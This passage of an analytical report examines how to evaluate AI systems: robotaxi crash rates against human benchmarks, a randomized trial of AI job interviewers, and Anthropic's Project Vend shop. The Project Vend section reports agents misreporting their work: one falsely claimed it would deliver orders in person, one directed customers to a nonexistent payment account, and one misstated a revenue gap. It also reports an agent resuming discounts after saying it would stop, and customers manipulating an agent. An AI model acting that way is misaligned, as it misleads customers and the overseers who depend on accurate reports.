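The practical obstacles are bigger. Somebody would have to record the human drivers' crashes as thoroughly as a robotaxi's sensors record its own. Riders could refuse the vehicle they were assigned, but pedestrians, who bear part of the risk, couldn't opt out of the trial. Robotaxis also drive empty between trips, and those miles can't be attributed to any rider. There is interference too, since a robotaxi that brakes early affects the cars behind it. And a company whose observational figures already look good has little to gain from a trial. Yet randomisation would supply a missing comparator. According to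 Waymo, no public data exist on the crashes and mileage of taxi and ride-hail drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

### Miles needed to show a low death rate

In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. By the rule of three, the distance is about 3 divided by the human death rate per mile:

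3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo had almost covered that distance by June 2026, but one of its cars had been involved in a fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit and killed them. A fair comparison has to count this death, even though Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, because the human death rate also includes deaths that the surviving driver didn't cause. With one death, the distance needed rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

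Either distance would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Let H be the human death rate per mile and A the fraction by which the cars improve on it. To have an 80% chance of showing an improvement with 95% confidence, the cars need

n = (1 − A) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (A² × H)

For a 20% improvement, this is

n = 0.8 × 6.19 / (0.04 × 0.0000000109) ≈ 11.3 billion miles

Over that distance, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and driverless cars about 99. Chance can easily move a count of 99 up or down by 20, so a shorter test would often miss the difference. Because A is squared, small improvements are extremely hard to detect, and detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for deaths and for more common events.

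| What the cars must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20%, if it equals this | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

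Driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years even at Waymo's 2026 pace of 50 million miles a quarter. The calculation also treats the human rate as fixed and exactly known, but that rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't prove a car safe by test-driving it before release, and they recommend also using simulation, focused tests and pilot schemes.

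A reply on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that nobody releases a car knowing only its mileage. Its author and colleagues instead calculated how much the miles driven add to the confidence engineers already have from design and testing. This is more realistic, but the result depends on how well the engineers can justify their initial confidence.

### Waymo's own figures

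Waymo's researchers have published their comparisons in peer-reviewed journals. The largest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The cars had significantly lower rates than human drivers for crashes with any reported injury, crashes with an airbag deployment, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the reduction in serious injuries as 85%.

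The largest reduction was at intersections, where rates of injury crashes between vehicles were 96% lower (95% interval 87 to 99) and rates of crashes with an airbag deployment were 91% lower (76 to 98). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo's cars.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles on surface streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts in the table follow from Waymo's published rates and totals. The intervals are calculated from those counts using a standard method that treats the human rate as exact.

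| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Rate per million miles, Waymo and human | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 and 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 and 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 0.67 and 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85) |

These reductions are too large to be due to chance. The figure in the first row is the least certain, because Waymo leaves out crashes when it can't get a police report confirming their severity. Still, three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction only from 95% to 90%.

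The reduction in injury crashes varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

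### Independent checks

The best outside analysis is a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, crashes with the automation switched off, and events that weren't crashes, which left 736 records across all companies.

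Companies had to report almost any contact, including scrapes that a human driver would never report to the police. The three researchers therefore read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring the cost of the car's exposed sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo car.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo replied that the study "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses", according to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026).

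The judgments were subjective, and the researchers knew that every account concerned an automated car. But Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 crashes they set aside, for a total of 203 reportable crashes.

Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure comes from two crashes, and the true rate could be from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

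Injury crashes were 81% less frequent for Waymo cars than for human drivers, partly because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to injure. The 81% also excludes seven crashes in which the injuries were unknown. If unknown injuries are counted as injuries in both groups, the reduction is 75%. If the empty cars had also been in injury crashes as often as the occupied ones, the reduction would be about 66%. Teoh and colleagues accept that having fewer people at risk can be a real benefit to the public, though robotaxis could cancel out that benefit by adding traffic.

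The study was only partly independent because Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports. IIHS checked only the classification of the crashes and the choice of human drivers for comparison. It could not calculate a rate for any other company, because the others publish little or no mileage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a news release from IIHS (2026), quotes the institute's president as saying that the federal data aren't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

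*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, which would require the missing mileage. It can therefore include every company that files federal reports. But a company's mix could match that of human drivers even if its cars crashed twice as often.

Insurance claims data do not depend on what people tell the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims over 25 million Waymo miles, according to *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study, so it is not fully independent either. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an association of American insurers, wants credible loss data on the frequency, severity and causes of crashes and on repair costs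 before its members price automated miles differently.

### Building the human benchmark

A human benchmark estimates how often human drivers would have crashed if they had driven the same miles. Location affects this estimate most. IIHS found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers across the San Francisco urban area, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo raises the police-reported rate by a factor of about 1.5 to allow for unreported crashes. It also weights the human rate towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which probably explains most of the remaining difference, since dense districts have more crashes.

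Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below its own human benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS benchmark. Waymo weights its benchmark by where its cars drive. This is sensible, because comparing cars in the city centre with drivers in the suburbs would be unfair, but the 90% figure depends heavily on it.

Road type is easier to match, and both analyses exclude freeways from the human data. Neither can match the time of day, because human mileage is available only as yearly totals. This matters because crash rates are higher late at night. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by hour, it is impossible to tell whether Waymo's cars drive more at night or perform worse then.

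Vehicles must also be counted the same way for human drivers and robotaxis. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that also crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as bad compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so this mistake nearly doubles a robotaxi's apparent risk.

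Waymo corrects for unreported crashes using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. This national estimate may not hold in each city. Without the correction, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

Some critics consider the average human driver a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. According to figures cited by Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the average includes old cars. In their view, the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

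Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars affect road safety as it is now. It tests its software against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the injury advantage would disappear only if attentive drivers crashed less than a fifth as often as average ones, which seems unlikely.

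Researchers must also choose whether to count all crashes or only those that the car caused. Waymo counts every crash in which its car hits something or is hit, whoever was to blame. The IIHS researchers judged Waymo's car to be the likely or possible main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. If every human crash involves an average of 1.8 vehicles and has one main contributor, the comparable human rate is about 2.3 per million miles, and Waymo's is 91% lower. This rough figure is close to the results from insurance claims, which also depend on liability.

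Counting all crashes, not just those the car is blamed for, is still the safer choice for a main result. A car that brakes for no good reason can get hit from behind, and the police will usually blame the other driver.

### One record with three results

In one example from the IIHS data, the choice of benchmark reverses the conclusion. Driverless Waymo cars had 372 crashes of any size in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Waymo's cars would appear to crash 83% more often than human drivers if this rate were compared with the human rate for police-reported crashes only.

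That comparison counts every scrape on one side and only police-reported crashes on the other. One way to repair it is to add an estimate of the crashes that human drivers never report. Waymo's page cites a federal estimate that 60% of property damage crashes go unreported, as well as 32% of injury crashes:

1.49 / 0.68 + 2.57 / 0.40 ≈ 8.6 crashes per million miles

Here the human rate is 1.49 for injury crashes and 2.57 for all others. The other way is to remove Waymo's minor crashes, as IIHS did.

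| Waymo crashes counted | Human crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 | Police-reported | 7.4 | 4.1 | 83% higher |
| All 372 | Police-reported plus estimated unreported | 7.4 | 8.6 | 14% lower |
| The 64 that a reasonable person would report | Police-reported | 1.3 | 4.1 | 68% lower |

The first result is a mistake, and the second is too sensitive to the estimate of unreported crashes to rely on. Elsewhere on the same page, Waymo gives the unreported share of property damage crashes as 69.7%, and using that number changes "14% lower" to "30% lower". Many scrapes that a robotaxi's sensors record are also too small to appear in any survey of human drivers.

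The third result is the most useful of the three because it compares crashes of roughly similar severity. The same caution applies to counts in the news, such as the 797 Waymo crashes in six months that Infobae reports from federal records. Without the mileage and the reporting threshold, that number can't show whether the cars are safe.

### Mild crashes and near misses as evidence about deaths

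The IIHS researchers found no fatal crash involving a driverless car in their data, but Waymo's 50 million miles are too few for this to be strong evidence that its cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. In the same places, human drivers were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the 1.09 in the RAND calculation partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would average 1.1 fatal crashes, and would have none about a third of the time.

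At the same rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles to June 2026 would produce about six. Waymo would need to have had no more than one to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better.

Developers therefore use leading indicators, frequent events they expect to rise or fall along with the rare harm. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough to detect moderate to large changes in low-severity collisions, but not in severe ones. Near misses provide more data. When a safety driver takes over, engineers can simulate whether the car would otherwise have hit anything. The result depends on how they assume the other driver would have reacted.

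The simplest way to estimate deaths from mild events is to assume a fixed ratio between them. Waymo's data allow a partial test. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so a fixed ratio would predict about 10 serious ones, but they had about 3. Extrapolating from the milder crashes would therefore have underestimated the benefit, probably because many of the remaining crashes involve being hit from behind in city traffic, which seldom causes serious injury.

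A fleet's crash count could just as easily improve while its death rate rose. This would happen if the fleet halved its scrapes in car parks but had a rare fault that made it miss stopped lorries at high speed. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Such crashes are useful for estimating repair bills but provide little evidence about how people die on the road.

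An indicator could be trusted if changes in it had predicted changes in deaths across many fleets, but no driverless fleet has had enough deaths to check this. For now, serious injuries are the best substitute for deaths, because they come from the crashes most like fatal ones, and 58 expected cases are enough to detect a large difference.

### What the average leaves out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her. It then pulled over, its standard response to a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors ended the robotaxi business the following year.

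After a human driver struck a pedestrian, a Cruise driverless car also hit the pedestrian, then pulled over with the person trapped underneath. Pulling over was meant to be the safe fallback, but here it was more dangerous than staying still. A crash rate would include this incident as one collision and would not show what the car did afterwards. Cruise recalled the software in its whole fleet so that its cars would stay still after such a crash.

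The case also shows how much crash rates depend on honest reporting. Cruise's first report to the federal road safety agency left out the dragging, and the company later admitted filing a false report. Both Waymo's figures and the IIHS study rely on companies' own reports. Waymo argues that it is highly unlikely to have missed an injury crash, because its sensors detect even minor contact and the agency can investigate inconsistencies. Waymo also publishes detailed records, which make its reports easier to check than Cruise's were.

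Some dangerous behaviour causes no crash. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo recalled its software that December. The company said that nobody had been hurt and its cars hit far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but that their behaviour around buses should be better.

Both parts of the reply are reasonable, but a pedestrian injury rate over hundreds of millions of miles can't reveal a fault that appears only near a stopped bus. The right measure is how often the fault occurs per encounter with a stopped bus. Human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally, so a fair judgment would need their rate per encounter too.

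When Waymo paused its freeway service over construction sites in 2026, federal data listed no freeway construction incident involving its cars in Phoenix. The company acted on evidence that does not appear in crash rates. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's report that company safety dashboards can work as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. To match police data, Waymo's dashboard also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi's sudden stop made two other cars collide, the figures would not include it.

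In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Waymo said its car had slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14, according to its model. That comparison starts when the child came into view, but a careful driver who saw children arriving at a school might already have been driving slower than 17 miles per hour.

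## AI interviewers in hiring

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned job interviews to human interviewers or an AI system. The experiment ran from March to June 2025 at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company in the call-centre group Teleperformance. The company was recruiting customer service staff in the Philippines for jobs that paid about $280 to $435 a month.

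### The AI asks and people decide

The AI system interviews applicants by phone, tells them at the start that it is an AI, and follows the same guide as the human recruiters. The guide covers up to 14 topics, including shift work, career goals and past jobs. The AI can ask follow-up questions without anyone's approval, but it can't make or refuse a job offer. Applicants who complete the interview take a test of English and analytical skills. A human recruiter then reviews the recording, the transcript and the test scores, and decides whether to make an offer.

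The interviewer still affects which applicants reach that decision. Human recruiters ended about 25% of their transcribed interviews early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the site. The AI ended 7% of its interviews early for this reason and crashed in another 7%. A crash could end an application that no recruiter had decided to reject.

The company received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these to the AI, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The company set these shares and ran the randomisation, using code the researchers helped to write. It had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as the company's chief AI economist.

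The experiment tests an AI that collects information, so the results may not apply to systems with more influence over hiring. For example, HireVue's new voice interviewer also ranks candidates for recruiters, according to Entrepreneur's *Job-Seekers Are Facing a ‘Jarring’ New Interview Experience*.

### From the interview to the first month

Jabarian and Henkel (2025) listed interview completion as a key outcome in their preregistration, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI*. The paper instead lists job offers first among its three main outcomes. Its closest measure of completion is the share of transcripts in which the interview opened and closed naturally and covered at least eight topics, which was 42% with the AI and 39% with human recruiters. This comparison is weak because the paper's sample sizes imply that transcripts exist for about 68% of applications in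 the AI group but only 14% in the human group, and those 14% may not be typical.

Recruiters scored interviews from 1 to 3. Among people who applied in person, the average was 2.01 after an AI interview and 1.90 after a human one. The AI group had fewer scores of 1 (15%, against 28%) but did not have more scores of 3. The scores aren't strictly comparable because recruiters knew who had done each interview, and they were judging their own conversations in human interviews and recordings in AI ones. Recruiters also relied less on the AI's interviews. A rise of one standard deviation in the interview score was associated with a 9-percentage-point rise in the chance of an offer after a human interview and a 4-point rise after an AI one.

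The table shows what happened next, as a share of everyone assigned to each interviewer. The intervals are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.6) |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.4) |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) |

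In relative terms, offers rose by 12%, starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. The analysis is by intention to treat, so these gains account for crashes and for applicants who refused to talk to an AI. Allowing for similarities between applicants with the same recruiter widens the interval for offers to 0.3–1.7 points.

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI group had about ten more offers, ten more starts and eight more people still in the job after a month. The offers alone would be poor evidence that the AI interviews well, because an interviewer that helped weak applicants sound competent would also lead to more offers. But many of those extra hires would then fail their training or leave, which doesn't seem to have happened.

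Retention rose 17% because the AI interviews led more people to start work. The same share of starters stayed in both groups, with 82% still there a month later.

A month is also a short time in an industry where, by one American estimate, up to 60% of workers leave each year. Jabarian says in Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* that the better retention lasted up to four months. In the later version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

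Later outcomes, such as one-month retention, reflect the quality of hiring better but are harder to measure precisely, because fewer applicants reach them and because background checks, family duties and rival job offers also affect them. For an 80% chance of detecting a 12% rise in offers, a trial needs about 12,000 applicants in each group. It needs about 24,000 to detect the same rise in one-month retention, and would need about 92,000 if other causes diluted that rise to 6%.

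Applicants said the AI and human interviewers treated them similarly. Asked on a ten-point scale how willing they were to recommend the company, the AI group averaged 8.97 and the human group 8.84, a difference that could be due to chance. Applicants found the AI less natural. A smaller share reported gender discrimination with the AI (3.3%, against 6.0%), but the human figure comes from only about 20 people. Only 14% of applicants sent the survey completed it, and those who had hung up on the AI probably had little interest in answering.

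These reports might also be worse if the AI made the decisions, since the company told applicants that a person would make them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites two studies in which adding a manager's review after an AI-based rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation.

### Who chooses the AI

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. Many may simply have wanted an earlier slot, which makes the figure weaker evidence of a preference for AI. The invitation page said that applicants could do an AI interview whenever they liked, while a human interview depended on the recruiter's availability.

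The choice group is useful mainly because it shows how people who choose the AI differ from people in general. A company that let everyone choose and then compared the results would measure two things at once:

gap between choosers = effect of the interviewer + difference between the people who choose

On an English test scored on a six-level scale, applicants who chose the AI interviewer scored 0.23 levels lower than those who chose a person. Among applicants randomly assigned an interviewer, the gap was 0.09. Choice accounts for the other 0.14, since applicants who chose the AI scored 0.04 below those assigned to it, and applicants who chose a person scored 0.10 above those assigned to one. Without the assigned groups, the company could have attributed the whole 0.23 to the AI.

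The 0.09 difference may reflect who took the test rather than an effect on anyone's English. Applicants took the test after the interview, and the AI ended fewer interviews early, so more weak applicants may have reached the test. Adjusting for things the company already knew, such as the job posting and how the person had applied, reduces the difference due to choice from 0.14 to about 0.04.

The choice group as a whole can still be compared fairly with the two assigned groups, because chance decided who got to choose. About 9.2% of the choice group received offers, a rate between those of the other two groups. Offering a choice therefore doesn't seem to have undone the AI's advantage.

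Employers could also use the choice as information about the applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the experiment's data. In the model, workers gain and employers lose if employers ignore the choice. If employers use it, strong applicants gain and weak ones do worse than under random assignment. These results depend on the model's assumptions about what applicants know.

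In *Better Together* (2025), another field experiment with real jobs, only about 25% of the applicants invited to a 30 to 40 minute AI interview completed it. Those who did were probably more motivated to get the job, so differences in outcomes between them and the other applicants would partly reflect motivation.

Estimates of how many people refuse AI interviews vary widely. In the Philippine experiment, 5% of the AI's transcribed interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to it. HireVue says 4% opted out at one of its clients, according to Money Talks News' *It’s a ‘Paradox’*. But 38% of American job seekers in a survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse said they had withdrawn from a hiring process because it included an AI interview (Black Enterprise's *24% Of AI-Generated Job Interviews Go Down After-Hours*, 2026). The figures are partly compatible, because a person who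 applies for thirty jobs and withdraws from one because of an AI interview counts towards the 38%.

### Ten posts and two groups

Suppose a company has ten jobs and 200 applicants. In a trial, an AI interviews half of them and people interview the rest. Recruiters slightly prefer what they hear in the AI's interviews and give that group six of the ten offers.

| Arrangement | Offers after AI interviews | Offers after human interviews | Total offers |
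|---|---|---|---|
| People interview everyone | None | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 |
| Trial | 6 of 100 (6%) | 4 of 100 (4%) | 10 |
| The AI interviews everyone | 10 of 200 (5%) | None | 10 |

The AI group received six offers, 50% more than the human group's four, but using the AI for everyone would not increase the total. The AI group's extra offer came from the human group, which would otherwise have had five. This effect is called interference, and enrolling more applicants doesn't remove it.

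The number of jobs was less limited at PSG Global Solutions. Recruiters judged each applicant against a quality standard rather than against other applicants, and high staff turnover kept demand for new hires steady. But each site also had monthly hiring targets, so some applicants may have received offers at the expense of others. If the targets had no effect, the 12% rise in offers is a good estimate for full adoption. If they completely fixed the number of offers, full adoption would produce no rise. The true figure is probably closer to 12% than to zero, but the trial can't show how close.

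The gain in retention would also shrink, from 17% to 5%, if the number of offers were fixed. With the AI, 55.6% of offers led to someone still working a month later, compared with 53.1% with human interviewers, and this difference could be due to chance. If the number of people who could start work were fixed, there would be no gain, because 82% of starters stayed in both groups.

Randomising by site stops the two groups of applicants from competing for the same posts. A trial might have twenty sites, each with ten posts and 200 applicants, with AI interviewers at ten sites and human interviewers at the other ten. Each site would make ten offers, so the trial would correctly show no gain in offers. Any benefit would have to appear in the quality of the ten people each site hires, for example if seven of them are still in the job after a month instead of six.

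A single site can instead switch between AI and human interviews in randomly ordered periods. The periods have to be much longer than the hiring process, because a job left unfilled in one period may go to an applicant from the next. In the experiment, successful remote applicants typically took about three weeks from application to first day.

Randomising by site, or by site and week, is less precise than randomising individual applications. The 53,660 applications in the two assigned groups came through 26 sites. If outcomes at the same site had a correlation of just 0.01, randomising by site would give only as much precision as about 2,500 independent applications. Randomising each site afresh every week for 13 weeks would raise that to about 21,000, close to the 24,000 needed to detect a 12% rise in offers. But the hiring process takes much longer than a week, so there would be more carryover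 between weeks.

A cheaper check is to vary the AI's share of interviews between sites, say 20% at some and 80% at others, while still randomising applicants within each site. If applicants interviewed by humans get fewer offers at sites where the AI's share is high, they are losing jobs to applicants interviewed by the AI.

Recruiters' time and job openings were both limited. Among successful remote applicants, the AI group got an interview sooner but then waited a median of 6.7 days for a decision, compared with 2.6 days in the human group. Using the AI for everyone would free recruiters from interviewing but give them more recordings to review, so the wait could become longer or shorter than in the trial.

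### Rejected applicants and rehearsed answers

More than 90% of applicants got no offer, so nobody knows how they would have done in the job. Because applicants were randomised, each group started with about the same share of people who would have stayed for a month if hired. Eight more of these people per 1,000 applicants were hired in the AI group, so the AI interviewer probably missed about eight fewer. But the trial can't show whether either interviewer missed 20 good applicants per 1,000 or 200.

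Differences between recruiters could narrow this down. The company's software assigned applicants to recruiters in rotation, and some recruiters made offers much more readily than others. Lenient recruiters therefore hired some people whom stricter colleagues would have rejected, and researchers could check how long those people stayed. Hiring a small random sample of applicants from just below the bar would be more direct, but few employers would want to pay for it.

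The applicants whom the AI misses could also come mostly from one group. Some applicants complained that it misunderstood them, and a system that mishears a regional accent will mishear everyone who has it, whereas a human recruiter with the same difficulty affects only the applicants they interview. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote a Stanford study that found racial disparities in AI screening, made a similar point to USA Today about algorithms that repeat the same mistakes, according to Money Talks News. An overall rise in offers could hide a fall for a small group, so a trial should report offers and retention by group.

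Human interviewers can also be biased, so they are not a neutral standard for judging AI. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment on recorded interviews and AI assessment, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments but not in the AI's. This experiment and the Stanford study both concern AI that evaluates applicants, so neither shows whether an AI that only asks questions treats groups equally.

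Applicants may also learn to prepare for the AI. Most people in the experiment had never talked to an AI interviewer, whereas 63% of the job seekers in Greenhouse's April 2026 survey had completed an AI-led interview. A fixed interview guide is easy to rehearse, and *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* notes that AI can also conduct practice interviews. If most applicants learn to give the same polished answers, the interview will do less to separate strong applicants from weak ones.

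No published trial appears to have measured this effect. An employer that adopts the AI could measure it by continuing to assign a small random share of applicants to human interviewers. If rehearsal weakens the AI's interviews more than the human ones, the AI's advantage in retention should shrink over time.

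## Agents given a shop or a trading account

A shop's accounts show a profit or a loss every week, whereas an employer may wait months to learn whether a new recruit was a good choice. Profit is also what the owner of a shop or a trading account usually wants, so a trial can measure it directly instead of using a surrogate. Several companies have therefore given language models real money and published the results. These results are hard to interpret because a profit can come from luck or from conduct that no owner would accept.

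### A fridge in an office

In spring 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack, the office's messaging system. It was instructed to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

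Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and charged the agent by the hour. Because the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, they also acted as its wholesaler without telling it. This arrangement limited the damage the agent could do, but the trial therefore provides little evidence about how the agent would handle a real supplier.

The shop lost money, and Anthropic's chart shows its net value falling from about $1,000 to below $800. The agent passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, saying only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. The agent bought many of them and sold them at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this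 out, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it began offering them again within days.

Some failures would barely show up in the financial records. For a while the agent told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. On 1 April it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

### Better results for unclear reasons

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer Claude models and gave the agent a customer database, a web browser and a record of what each item had cost. The agent could also take payment before ordering, but it still needed a person's approval for every purchase. A second agent acted as chief executive, and a third designed custom clothing and other merchandise. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London.

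Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared. The sums were small. In one message, the agent acting as chief executive reported revenue of $2,649 against a quarterly target of $15,000, and misstated the remaining gap by about $64. People running trials should take such figures from the payment system rather than from the agents.

This before-and-after comparison can't show which change helped, because almost everything changed at once. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a rule that the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It suspects that the chief executive agent did more harm than good. After that agent was introduced, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.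 Anthropic could have tested its suspicion easily by switching the chief executive on and off in randomly chosen weeks.

Anthropic's staff had also grown tired of pressing the agent for discounts, which would have improved the results even if the agent had learned nothing. When Anthropic and Andon Labs put a machine in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, the new customers quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

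In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a full-sized shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna chooses the products and prices, and it advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves. Early on, Luna muddled staff schedules and, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), ordered far too many candles.

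Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely. Andon Labs doesn't appear to have published the shop's accounts since. By June the company was also running cafés on the same principle, with a lead agent directing others that handled purchasing, logistics and customer messages (Fortune, 2026). More businesses will provide more evidence, but a weakness in their shared software could affect all of them.

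### Running the same shop many times

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. A simulation allows researchers to start any number of shops with the same money, stock and customers, and so to measure how much of the result is chance. Suppose that the final balance varies from run to run with a standard deviation of $1,000, and that researchers run each of two models n times. The standard error of the difference between their average balances is

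1,000 × √(2/n)

The standard error of the difference between two models' average results is about $1,400 with one run each, so a $500 lead is almost no evidence that one model is better. Running each model 50 times reduces the standard error to $200, which makes the same lead strong evidence. Researchers can also remove a single component, such as the chief executive agent, and keep everything else the same. If an agent goes bankrupt, they lose only computing time.

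But simulated customers can do only what the simulation allows, and a designer would be unlikely to include a craze for tungsten cubes. Anthropic gives the variety of unexpected situations as one reason for opening a real shop. Running a simulation more times does not make its customers more realistic. The two kinds of test work best together, because a real shop can reveal a new type of failure, which researchers can then add to the simulation to measure how often each model fails that way.

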